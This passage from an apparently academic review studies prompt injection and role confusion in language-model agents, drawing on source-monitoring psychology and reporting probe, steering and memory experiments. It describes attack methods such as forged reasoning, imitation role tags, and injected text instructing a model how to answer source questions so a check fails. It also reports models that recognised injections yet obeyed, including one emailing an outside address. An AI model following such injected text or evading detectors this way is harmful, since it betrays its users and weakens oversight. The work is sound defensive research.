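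In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) make a similar distinction between instructions and facts. They point out that training in the instruction hierarchy doesn't establish whether a factual statement in a tool result is correct. An agent could refuse to let a document override its instructions and still accept the document's false account of the task.

They tested this weakness by asking eight models trivia questions, then asking them again with a note saying that a verified source endorsed a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the claim of verification had the most.

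Most of the models were less likely to adopt the same wrong answer when a user who claimed to be an expert endorsed it. So mistaking the note for the user's opinion probably doesn't explain why they followed it. But "verified" was only a word in the prompt, and a model that accepted it also accepted an unsupported claim about the source. These results are therefore closer to the example of the stranger writing on the boss's behalf than to that of the altered table of opening hours. Kumar and Chopra tested only the models' answers, not whether an agent would act on them.

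### Whether the model can still read the tag

Ye and colleagues support the second premise with the finding that text written in a user's style scores high on Userness even under a tool tag. But a probe measures activations along the directions it learned in training, and the true tag might be readable along a different direction.

A small invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations carry information about the role:

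first number = tag + 3 × style

second number = tag

Here the tag is +1 for reasoning and −1 for anything else. The style is +1 for text that sounds like reasoning, −1 for text that sounds like something else and 0 for neutral text. On neutral web text, both numbers equal the tag, so training a probe on such text does not favor either number, and the probe will probably weight them equally. If an attacker puts forged reasoning in a user message, the tag is −1 and the style is +1, so the numbers are 2 and −1. Their sum is 1, so the probe classifies the text as reasoning. The second number still gives the correct tag, and later layers could use it.

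Ye and colleagues report that style outweighed the tags from the early layers onward. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because they used the same kind of probe at every layer. Probes trained on text whose style and tag disagree would be a better test. Edelman and colleagues took a step towards this by training probes on whole conversations.

Kumar and Chopra found that two directions in a model's activations can overlap almost completely and still have different effects. They measured how the activations shifted when a verified source endorsed a wrong answer and when a user did. The directions of the two shifts had a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. At 0.95, the part of one direction that the other lacks is still 31% of its length, since √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31. They then removed each direction from the activations and measured how many percentage points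 this changed the rate at which the model accepted the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Endorsed by source | Endorsed by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss, removing either the source direction or the user direction mainly affected the matching kind of endorsement. The separation was only partial in OLMo, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. The result for a fourth model, OLMo-2, was unclear because removing an unrelated direction had a similar effect. Still, the clearer cases show that two signals can share a large component without being interchangeable.

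Some evidence also suggests that models register an injection as tool text. Dong and colleagues trained linear probes on eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The best probe for each model ranked a turn with an injection above a clean one 93% to 98% of the time, on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were not in the training data.

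Such a probe detects an injection without identifying its speaker, so the researchers also measured how far each model agreed with various statements about what it had just read. One statement was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. Qwen3-8B's agreement with it distinguished exposed turns from clean ones 94.7% of the time. A model that agrees with this statement has connected the directive with the tool, which fits poorly with the idea that it mistakes the directive for the user's. But the statement mentions a tool output, so the model may have made the connection only because the researchers prompted it to.

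An alarm from a probe is weaker evidence of what a model represents. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that probes trained in the standard way also flagged most tool outputs that contained no attack. At the default threshold, the median false-alarm rate was 80% for clean versions of attacked outputs and 90% for harmless instructions, so a flag on any single turn is little evidence of an attack.

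The correct tag may be available in the model but have no influence on the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues could accept this and still say that attackers control the representation that guides behaviour. The argument would then depend on showing which representation that is.

### Changing the representation directly

Ye and colleagues showed that rewriting forged reasoning in plainer language makes the attack fail, and that a probe's score predicts which attacks succeed. The rewriting is a real intervention, but it may change more than the perceived source. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the link between score and success "confirms the causal pathway" from style through role confusion to a successful attack. They now write that it "supports the pathway", although they still call confusion a causal driver elsewhere.

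A cleaner experiment would leave the text alone and change only how the model represents the speaker. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction d to an activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

If d represents the user role, a negative α should make a hidden command seem less like the user's. If role confusion causes compliance, the attack should then fail more often.

*CounterSteer* (2026) ran this test on two open models and got different results. Steering the user-role direction changed the attack success rate in gpt-oss-20b, but steering at matched strength had no effect in Qwen3-30B. Another direction, derived from whether the model followed injections, did have an effect in Qwen. Userness also did not predict attack success in Qwen.

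This is a serious problem for a general theory of role confusion. Ye and colleagues found that user messages kept 76% Userness under a tool tag in what is probably the same Qwen model. So it seems that Qwen confuses the roles, as measured by a probe, but that this confusion doesn't explain why it obeys. The result in gpt-oss-20b is more favourable to the theory, but the role direction overlaps substantially with the direction for following injections. Steering along the role direction therefore also pushes the model towards or away from obeying, whichever role it assigns to the text.

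The failure in Qwen might mean only that the researchers' direction missed the features the model uses to identify speakers. But they also found a direction that separated attacks cleanly, and steering along it left the success rate unchanged at about 30%. A probe can evidently classify well by detecting a by-product of the model's decision.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes a related intervention in Qwen models. The researchers ran the model on two inputs, a donor and a recipient, and replaced the recipient's position along the role direction with the donor's:

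h′ = h + (d · h(donor) − d · h) d

The replacement changed only the component along d. At some layers, a probe could read the role but the replacement had little effect on the model's choice of tool. The replacement strongly changed that choice only at later layers. However, the donor and recipient also called for different tools, so the replacement may have carried over some information about the tool. When the researchers tested real attacks, they swapped whole activations, which shows where the decision forms but doesn't isolate the effect of the role.

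Kumar and Chopra offer the best evidence that changing the apparent speaker changes a model's behaviour, though only for factual claims, not commands. They took the difference between activations for a source's endorsement and a user's, removed what the two had in common, and added or subtracted the remainder while keeping the prompt the same. Pushing a source's endorsement towards the user made the model less likely to accept the endorsed wrong answer, and the opposite push made it more likely. In three open models, the push towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two kinds of endorsement.

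The researchers caution that this may change more than the speaker's identity. One of their prompts introduced the speaker as a verified expert source and the other as the user, so the speakers also differed in expertise. The model may have treated the claim as less credible because it treated the speaker as less reliable, whoever the speaker was.

### Recognising the risk and obeying anyway

Even if misattribution causes some injections to succeed, correcting it would stop only those that depend on it. Let m be the share of injections that a model takes for the user's words, and suppose it takes the rest for tool text. If c(user) and c(tool) are the chances that it complies in each case, then

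attack success rate = m × c(user) + (1 − m) × c(tool)

With perfect attribution, m is zero and injections succeed at a rate of c(tool). If m starts at 0.5, c(user) is 0.9 and c(tool) is 0.1, perfect attribution lowers the success rate from 50% to 10%. If c(tool) is 0.4 instead, the rate falls only from 65% to 40%. The argument's conclusion therefore requires c(tool) to be close to zero.

Dong and colleagues' results suggest that this is not true of every model. They examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and their probe had flagged it. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge each turn from Qwen3-8B's reasoning and next action.

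| Judgement | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the risk but took no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Never considered the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

The 47.0% includes attacks that failed later, so it is not an attack success rate. We can estimate how many failed from other figures in the study. In the safe category, the attack eventually failed in 92.9% of turns, or about 130 of 140. These made up 47.8% of all turns in which the attack eventually failed, so the total was about 272. The remaining 142 were among the 494 turns without an effective defence, which means the attack succeeded in about 352 of those 494.

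Attacks succeeded in 352 of the undefended turns, and in between 44% and 85% of those the model had recognised the risk and said so. The lower figure, 156 turns, assumes that it also did so in all 142 undefended turns that ended harmlessly.

Qwen3-8B had not necessarily identified the speaker. The judge, GPT-5.4, used a category that covered any recognition of malicious instructions, untrusted content or a conflict with the original task, and a model can notice a conflict while unsure who created it. GPT-5.4 also saw neither the user's request nor the injected text, which must have made some judgements harder. Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025, and the researchers tested it on two of the settings it handled worst.

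The probe for Qwen3-8B was slightly more accurate than the one for GLM-5.2, a far larger model, yet attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen and 0.4% against GLM. A more readable sign of the injection therefore doesn't explain why GLM is safer. Probes also worked on two Qwen models before their chat training, so the signal doesn't depend on that training. In the three models that resisted attacks best, the probe's score followed most closely the model's agreement that injected instructions might be influencing its plans. Dong and colleagues suggest that these models connect the signal to their next action more effectively.

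A defence from the same study gives some support to the argument for misattribution. When the probe raised an alarm, the researchers inserted at the start of the model's reasoning a short statement that it had just read untrusted tool content and must not carry out tasks from it. The attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for the larger Qwen3.5-27B. A safety reminder in every tool result reduced the rate for Qwen3-8B only to 18.2%. The inserted statement probably benefits from the same trust in reasoning that makes forged reasoning effective.

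But the passage supplies both the source and the rule, so it would correct both misattribution and disobedience. It also sometimes failed. In 108 of 4,260 runs at different alarm thresholds, the model received the passage and still did what the attacker wanted. In one of these, the user asked for a French restaurant in Paris that opened on Sundays. The model reasoned only about restaurants, chose one, and then sent an email to an outside address that the user never mentioned.

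Even when nobody is attacking them, models fail to act on what they recognise. *SEAM* (2026) gave computer-use agents tasks in which a fact about a person on one screen made an action on a later screen harmful. Agents that reasoned before acting often stated the conflict and confirmed the action anyway. Agents that did not reason first failed to mention the fact in 98.8% of harmful runs. *SEAM* cautions that written reasoning need not reflect what drives an action, and the same caution applies to Qwen's statements about risk. If the gap between recognising a problem and acting on it is this general, identifying speakers better is unlikely to close it.

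### How much each failure explains

The evidence for misattribution is strongest for forged reasoning. Removing the style reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 10%, so style accounts for about five-sixths of the successes. Misattribution explains all of those successes only if style works entirely by changing the perceived source. Nobody has a comparable figure for commands that could pass for the user's, and the steering results suggest that it would differ greatly between gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B.

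The 44% to 85% range for disobedience comes from one small model under attacks it handles badly, and it is too high if the model was also confused about who was speaking in some of those turns. Misplaced trust has no measured share. A test that counts how often an agent carries out an attacker's instructions doesn't count a false opening time that the agent copies into a calendar.

Studying all three failures in the same set of successful attacks would help. Researchers could ask the model after each attack who had requested the action, then rerun the attack with the model's representation of the speaker changed and see whether it still works. For closed models, only the companies that run them can change that representation.

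## What the psychology predicts, and how the predictions have fared

If models misjudge who is speaking for the same reasons people do, research on people should help predict when models will make this mistake. Six predictions follow from the source monitoring framework and the experiments behind it.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models confuse similar sources more often | Supported |
| Models lose the source of a claim before its content | Supported for summaries and stored memories, untested within a single input |
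| Asking about the source reduces errors | Supported for specific questions, but general warnings do little |
| Expectations about who would say something fill gaps | Untested |
| Doubtful items drift towards one source | Supported in one memory test, with large differences between models |
| Confidence is a poor guide to correct attribution | Supported after a delay, contradicted without one |

Few of the researchers set out to test a psychological theory, and many results can be made to fit the framework after the fact. A result is therefore stronger evidence if it could easily have gone the other way.

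### Similar sources

People who imagined words in a speaker's voice later confused them with words the speaker had said. The nearest equivalent in models is forged reasoning, which works far better when it is written in the target model's own style than in plain prose.

Resemblance matters for facts as well as for reasoning. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied software that works out from the user's request which actions an agent may take and blocks the rest. This becomes harder in long sessions because of compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier messages with a model-written summary. In one test, the user had stated whom to pay, and a notice the agent read listed a different account as plain data. The user then asked the agent to pay the rent. One version of the software permitted a payment to the notice's account in 91%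 of cases when working from the summary, and another did so in 59%. The software never permitted it when working from the user's own words.

The models that wrote the summaries tended to flag injected instructions but rarely flagged injected data. Fei and colleagues point out that an instruction addressed to the model has no legitimate counterpart, whereas a false account number looks just like a true one. They prove that this limits any system that has only the text to go on:

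p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ TV

Here p(genuine) is the chance that the system accepts a record from a legitimate source, and p(forged) is the chance that it accepts an attacker's imitation. TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. The difference p(genuine) − p(forged) has the same form as the discrimination score d = H − F from the word-pair test, so the theorem limits discrimination.

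The theorem also makes the first prediction a less impressive success for psychology, because the theorem applies to any reader. The more specific psychological claim is that similarity causes errors when it affects the features a judge relies on. Edelman and colleagues' tests of Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 showed that those features differ between models.

### Obeying the system message in long conversations

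People often remember a message after they have stopped connecting it with its source. Something similar seems to happen when models follow the system message less reliably as a conversation goes on. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on 500 system messages, each with a five-turn conversation. After each turn, it measured the share of conversations in which every reply so far had obeyed the system message. The table shows GPT-4o's results for conversations whose turns did not depend on each other, alongside the results expected from a constant 77.8% chance of obeying on each turn.

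| Turns so far | Observed | Constant chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 36.6% |
| 5 | 26.4% | 28.5% |

A running score of this kind can only fall, and most of this fall can be explained without fading. There may still be modest fading. Some system messages are harder to obey than others, and conversations with the hard ones tend to fail early. That should have kept the later scores above the calculated ones.

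When each turn built on the last, GPT-4o's score fell from 84.8% to 33.7%, while a constant rate would have given 43.9%. But Qin and colleagues suggest that these conversations began with simpler requests, and mistakes also carried over from one turn to the next. When they replaced a model's earlier replies with correct ones, its later replies improved more in these conversations than in the others.

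They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a new one. In three open models, the system message's share of attention fell as the conversation continued. Some of this decline is automatic, because the shares add up to one and the conversation keeps adding tokens. Relabelling the system message as a user message hardly changed its share. None of these measurements shows whether a model that disobeyed the system message had lost track of where that message came from.

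### Systemness falls with position

Ye and colleagues measured this more directly in gpt-oss-20b. They took 200 real conversations, removed the tags, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at token 100. If the model relied on tags, Systemness should have jumped at that point. Instead, untagged text at the start scored close to 100%, the score fell almost steadily with position, and the tagged system prompt averaged only 5%. When they put the system prompt at the start, Systemness still fell rapidly with position.

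This is an effect of position, although it resembles fading. A person who forgets who made a remark knew at the time. In a model like gpt-oss-20b, however, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text cannot change them. The system prompt at token 100 had a low score as soon as the model read it, and the score would be the same ten thousand tokens later.

The scores help predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues took 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions from Geng and colleagues' study, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict when the model would follow the user's instruction. Given one prompt where the model followed it and one where it didn't, the ratio ranked the two correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for token count and 50% for guessing.

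The position effect has been proposed as an explanation for why system prompts lose priority as they get longer, with *SysBench* cited as evidence of that loss. But *SysBench* lengthened the conversation, not the system prompt, so its result and the position effect may have different causes. The evidence for the position effect also comes from a single model, and system prompt training varies a lot between models.

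### What survives in summaries and stored memories

When software rewrites a conversation, it can drop all record of where a claim came from. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversations to measure this. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle. The user stated the claim in one conversation, while in the other it came from a source like a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never endorsed it. A model then wrote memories of each conversation for later use.

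The researchers combined seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products, with seven models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unendorsed claims became memories that implied more authority than the claims' source had. The remaining combination avoided this only by leaving out every unendorsed claim.

On average, the models kept an unendorsed claim but lost the limits on its source in 17.8% of cases, kept both in 8.2%, and left out the claim in 74.0%. So when they kept a claim, they lost its source about 68% of the time (17.8 / 26.0). The comparison slightly favors claims over sources, because a memory can hardly record who made a claim without recording the claim. Still, the models could have kept the source much more often than they did.

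The harness can also remove the record of who wrote a text. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In all of them, the harness put the summary back into the string as a user message, although a model had written it and it could include text from documents. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) found that when the harness flattened the conversation into plain text before summarising it, the summaries attributed forged approvals to the user in 87% to 100% of cases. This never happened when the harness kept the roles separate.

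*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares how such content persists to the sleeper effect, in which a claim from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports results close to the strict version of that effect. Five models had to grant or refuse access requests after receiving a false claim that an employee named Alice was an administrator. When the claim included the word "probably", they granted at most about half of the requests it would have justified, and two granted none. The memory product mem0 rewrote casual remarks about Alice's promotion as plain, dated facts, and the agents then granted every request the false fact covered.

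However, the agents' caution depended much more on the hedge than on the source. Attributing the claim to a user without hedging it had little or no effect in four of the five models. Losing the source therefore explains only part of the change.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator but later lost that access. When the conversation mentioned the change, the stored memory was correct and the agent granted no improper requests. When it didn't, the agent granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with a second product, LangMem. In these cases, the stored memory left out the hedge and didn't show how old the information was.

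### General warnings and specific questions

Eyewitnesses made fewer errors when they had to say where they had encountered each object. The closest equivalent for forged reasoning is a small experiment by the researchers who devised the attack. They added a system prompt with an instruction to look out for fabricated user messages, especially imitation reasoning, and repeated the attack on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

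| Model | Success without warning | Success with warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 83% |

The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning and still failed to recognise the forgery, which the researchers take as evidence of a failure of perception. One reader replied that the ability to notice tampering seems to appear only in larger models. The test is also weak evidence against the prediction, because a general warning does not direct the model to check where any particular passage came from.

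Zhan and colleagues provide a clearer comparison. They gave agents a stored claim and a task that called for acting on the claim only if the user had made it. The table shows how often the agents wrongly acted on a claim from another source and how often they rightly acted on one from the user. The last column is the difference in percentage points, which measures how well the agents distinguished the two cases.

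| What the agent received | Wrong actions | Right actions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% | −0.9 |
| The claim and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% | −0.1 |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% | 13.1 |
| The claim alone, with a correct label for its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% | 48.1 |

The warning nearly halved both the wrong actions and the right ones. In the terms psychologists use for people, it made the criterion stricter without improving discrimination. It could hardly have done so, because the two versions of the claim were the same without a source.

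Kwon found an extreme case of this. An instruction not to trust the stored memory stopped the improper grants, but the agents also referred every request to somebody else when the memory was correct. Three models that could also check an official directory made the right decision every time. Labeling the memory as unverified, a milder warning, did not work reliably.

In the third row of Zhan and colleagues' table, the agents were shown the source but still acted wrongly 40.5% of the time. Like the students who could still name *Pravda* as an article's source, they did not always use this information.

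Asking about the source works better while the original conversation is still available. When Zhan and colleagues told models to keep a particular claim, the models' memories overstated its authority in 55.8% of cases. When they also told the models to preserve who had said it and whether the user had endorsed it, the rate fell to 9.9%. The models still kept 82.5% of unendorsed claims, compared with 83.5% before, so they were not just becoming more cautious. In Lindsay and Johnson's experiment, by contrast, the source question also reduced correct answers.

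The same study tested having a model name a source before an agent acts. The model identified the message that best supported each stored memory, and software looked up that message's role and attached a label. Wrong actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while right actions stayed at about 40%. The memory had kept the claim in only 139 of those 350 cases, so a true error rate of around 2% could still have produced no errors. The model also only had to find the right message, not judge who was speaking, because the software already had the role on record.

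### Guessing from expectation

When people have forgotten who said something, they tend to attribute it to someone who was likely to say it. Testing this in models would require varying how well a statement fits a speaker while keeping its style and position the same. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Two results suggest that models may use expectation to identify the speaker. Edelman and colleagues fooled several models by merging messages so that the content pointed to the wrong speaker, but this probably changed the style too. The high Systemness of untagged text at the start of the string could also be a sensible guess, because system prompts normally go there. But position apparently outweighed a genuine system tag at token 100. In Bayen and colleagues' work, expectation affected people's guesses about the source but not their memory of it. If a model's expectation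 can override a tag that is still there, it does more than guide guesses when source information is missing.

Researchers could quite easily adapt Bayen and colleagues' method by writing short statements in one neutral style, some typical of a library's web page ("The library closes on public holidays") and some typical of a user ("Mornings suit me best"). They would put each statement under both the user and the tool tag, then ask the model where it came from. If expectation only fills gaps, it should affect the answers only when the tags are missing. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) already adapts human memory experiments to agents and includes source credibility among the factors to test.

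### Where doubtful items go

In the delayed version of the word-pair test, models tended to call doubtful words external, as people do. But Ranjan and colleagues report that, without feedback, the larger Gemma with low-precision training got either all of its own words in a session right or all of them wrong. If it had judged each word separately, some sessions should have been mixed. The model may have settled on one answer early and repeated it because its previous answers were in the string, which would look like the human bias but have a different cause.

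The test also offered only two answers, and both a user and a web page count as external. For prompt injection, it matters a great deal which of them an agent takes to be the source of doubtful text. An agent that attributed all such text to a tool would be safe from most injections, though it might ignore some real requests. The agents in Zhan and colleagues' study acted on unattributed claims about half the time, as if the user had made them, but they may have done so without forming any view of who made them.

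### Confidence

After a delay, the models in the word-pair test were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. When the source question came immediately, they were more confident in correct answers, even after Ranjan and colleagues allowed for differences between models. Confidence therefore seems to be of some use in judging accuracy while the evidence is recent.

Even then, the format of the test made a difference. For the smaller standard Gemma, the association between confidence and accuracy was 0.77 when it answered everything in one reply and −0.28 when it answered in successive turns. A value of 1 means that confidence is always higher for correct answers, and −1 means that it is always lower. In the delayed test, Ranjan and colleagues could calculate the association in fewer than half of the possible cases, because it is undefined when a model is always right, always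 wrong or always equally confident.

### Where the analogy breaks

Someone who has forgotten who made a remark has often lost that information for good. But when a model mistakes text from a web page for the user's, the role tag is still in its input, so the error is more like skimming a transcript without reading the speakers' names. Training could therefore improve defences by teaching a model to use the tag, whereas practice doesn't help people recover a source they never stored. The comparison with forgetting is closer after compaction, when the model has only a summary of the original messages.

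People also receive their own thoughts by a different route from other people's speech, while a model's earlier reasoning comes back to it as text. The "bread" experiment suggests that some models have a little internal evidence of whether they wrote a piece of text, but probably much less than people have. This difference may be why forged reasoning has no close human equivalent. A listener doesn't normally mistake a stranger's speech for a private thought.

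We could instead compare a model's written reasoning to a notebook and its activations to its thoughts. Forging the reasoning is then like adding an item to somebody's to-do list. A plausible item might well fool the owner. But people keep more of their memory outside the notebook than a model does, so they would be more likely to notice that they hadn't written the item, and they would probably also question a green shirt being given as a reason.

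Psychologists usually report how often people make mistakes on ordinary materials, whereas attackers look for the materials that cause mistakes. Suppose a model correctly attributes 99.9% of the sentences on web pages. An attacker who can test thousands of wordings needs to find only one that the model gets wrong, and can then use it against every copy of the model. Ye and colleagues raise a similar concern about shopping agents. A seller could test thousands of versions of a product page in a few hours to see which made an agent recommend the product, and the most effective version would work widely because a few models handle most of the traffic.

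These differences are easy to exaggerate. Instructions from a boss, a client and a stranger all reach a person through the same eyes and ears, and people often tell them apart by cues that anyone can copy. Phishing exploits the fact that many people recognise their bank's website by its logo and layout and never check the web address, which is much harder to fake. Phishing attackers also keep trying until something works, and the real address is visible on the screen, just as the tag is present in the model's input. Phishing is therefore a better human comparison for an injected web page than forgetting who told a joke.

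### What psychology adds to shortcut learning

Shortcut learning explains much of the evidence more simply. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that usually gives the right answer in training but isn't what makes the answer right. An image classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and then fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. On this account, models identify roles by the style and position of the text instead of by its tag. This explains their neglect of the tag better than source monitoring does, because the human theory is mainly about people who have no reliable label to consult. It also suggests training models on text whose style and tag disagree as a remedy.

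Psychology is more useful for deciding what to measure. It separates discrimination (how well an agent tells sources apart) from the criterion (how readily it acts), so a warning that halves the wrong actions may have made the agent more cautious without improving its judgement. It also treats remembering a claim, remembering its source and using that source as three abilities that can fail separately. In the memory experiments, participants who remembered a claim could still forget its source or fail to use what they knew about it. Security engineers could have drawn the same distinctions without psychology, since they routinely measure false alarms and keep records of where data came from.

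Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the source monitoring framework to design an agent memory called MEMIR, described in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. MEMIR stores the original words separately from the claims a model derives from them, and every claim must point to the words that support it. MEMIR averaged 48.3 on a benchmark of questions about 100,000-token conversations, compared with 40.7 for the best of five rival systems. On a second benchmark it led on most measures, but some rivals did better on questions that required combining several facts. The results show that keeping track of sources helps an agent answer questions, but they do not test whether it prevents injection, because neither benchmark included attacks.

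The two explanations also predict different results from better training. If models rely on style only as a convenient shortcut, enough training on mismatched text should stop them. If they are also inferring sources from incomplete evidence, some errors will remain where the evidence doesn't distinguish between sources. Fei and colleagues give an example in which a genuine notice and a forged one arrive through the same tool, so even a model that read every tag perfectly couldn't tell which one the landlord wrote.

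## Detecting injections from the model's view of the speaker

The harness inserts the role tags, so it always has the correct role for each stretch of text. If a probe can read the role that the model assigns to the same text, software can compare the two. Suppose somebody has added a line to the library's page, and the model represents that line as the user's. The line is tagged as part of a tool result, so the harness can detect the mismatch and stop the agent before the agent writes anything. Ye and colleagues left open whether such a mismatch could be used to flag injections. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues reported an alarm that works this way.

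Their probe gives each token in a tool result a probability of not being tool text, and the alarm uses the highest one:

score = max over tokens t of P(not tool | h(t))

The harness raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score is a maximum instead of an average, so an attacker can't lower it by surrounding a command with harmless text.

Such an alarm needs no examples of attacks, because it detects a disagreement about who is speaking, not suspicious wording. It can therefore catch only misattribution. If a page gives false opening hours, or contains a command that the model correctly attributes to the page but follows anyway, there is no mismatch to detect.

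### How to score an alarm

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Researchers often put off choosing one by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, with ties counting half:

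AUROC = P(attack scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Two alarms with the same AUROC can differ greatly in practice. Suppose one alarm scores 80% of attacks above every harmless input and scores the other 20% no differently from harmless inputs. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A second alarm scores 10% of harmless inputs above every attack and the other 90% below every attack, so its AUROC is also 0.9. If the operator accepts false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs, the first alarm catches about 80% of attacks and the second catches none. Edelman and colleagues therefore compare probes only at false-alarm rates below 1%.

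### Impersonating the user

Edelman and colleagues define role spoofing as an attack that gains unauthorised control of a model by impersonating the user. Role spoofing relies on the model respecting the order of authority, because the attacker wants the model to follow their instructions as if they came from the user, whereas many jailbreaks try to make the model ignore that order. The attacks in the study combined text that sounded like a user with ordinary characters that imitated role tags.

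A model may refuse an injected task because the task looks harmful, even if the model believes the user asked for it. To control for this, the researchers also had the real user request the same tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each model carried out in AgentDojo's simulated office.

| Model | User asks | Injection asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
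| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

The ratio also limits how much misattribution there can have been. Dividing the earlier formula for the attack success rate by c(user) gives

ratio = m + (1 − m) × c(tool) / c(user)

The last term can't be negative, so m, the share of injections the model mistakes for the user's words, is at most the ratio. Claude Opus 4.8 mistook at most about 63% of the injections for the user's words, subject to sampling error. The share was that high only if the model never obeyed text it recognised as a tool's. Opus 5's ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error.

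The test favored the attacker because Edelman and colleagues did not escape tool results, as many harnesses do. Escaping adds characters to show that a quotation mark or line break is only part of the text. With AgentDojo's normal formatting, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 87%, but the attack failed against Opus 5. When the researchers switched to another common format and escaped the attack's own characters, the ratios were 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Opus 5. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, whose developers report much lower attack success rates.

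The researchers also built a simpler test that drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool, so the attacker's tasks were on average no more suspicious than the user's. The injection worked at least 98.5% of the time against five models and 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Training against one kind of imitation

The obvious remedy is to train models on these attacks, but this can make them vulnerable to a different attack. Edelman and colleagues first tried such training on a tiny model with an artificial language in which users and tools tended to use different words. After ordinary training, tool messages filled with user-like words fooled the model, but imitation tags did not. They then trained it on tool messages with misleading words until those messages no longer fooled it, but imitation tags began to. The model had learned to look for something resembling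 a tag, but its training had not required it to tell real tags from imitations.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, which they fine-tuned to identify who had sent a message. The table shows how often the model was right about attacks that were not in its training data.

| Attack | Before training | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
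| Imitation of Qwen's own tags | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of other tags | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

All three versions answered every question about clean conversations correctly. Training on one kind of attack carried over well to new examples of that kind but hardly at all to the other kind. A developer could train on both, but an attacker might then find another cue.

### A probe trained on random tokens

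The simplest way to find out who a model thinks is speaking is to ask it. Edelman and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B who was speaking in passages from tool results, using 1,000 conversations in each condition. Both models misattributed part of every injected result and no part of any clean one, so their answers revealed every injection with no false alarms. But when the attacker included instructions in the tool result on how to answer such questions, Gemma's answers revealed none of the injections and Qwen's revealed a quarter. Questioning the model also takes a lot of extra computation.

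A probe can read the model's activations without asking the model anything. The researchers trained theirs on artificial conversations with correct tags, in which each message was a string of random tokens. Users, assistants and tools took turns in a partly random order, and the median message length was 40 tokens. The probe received activations from every layer and learned to separate tool tokens from user and assistant tokens. Each training run used 86,650 conversations, none of which contained an attack. On the same test, the probe flagged every injection, including those that included instructions on how the model should answer.

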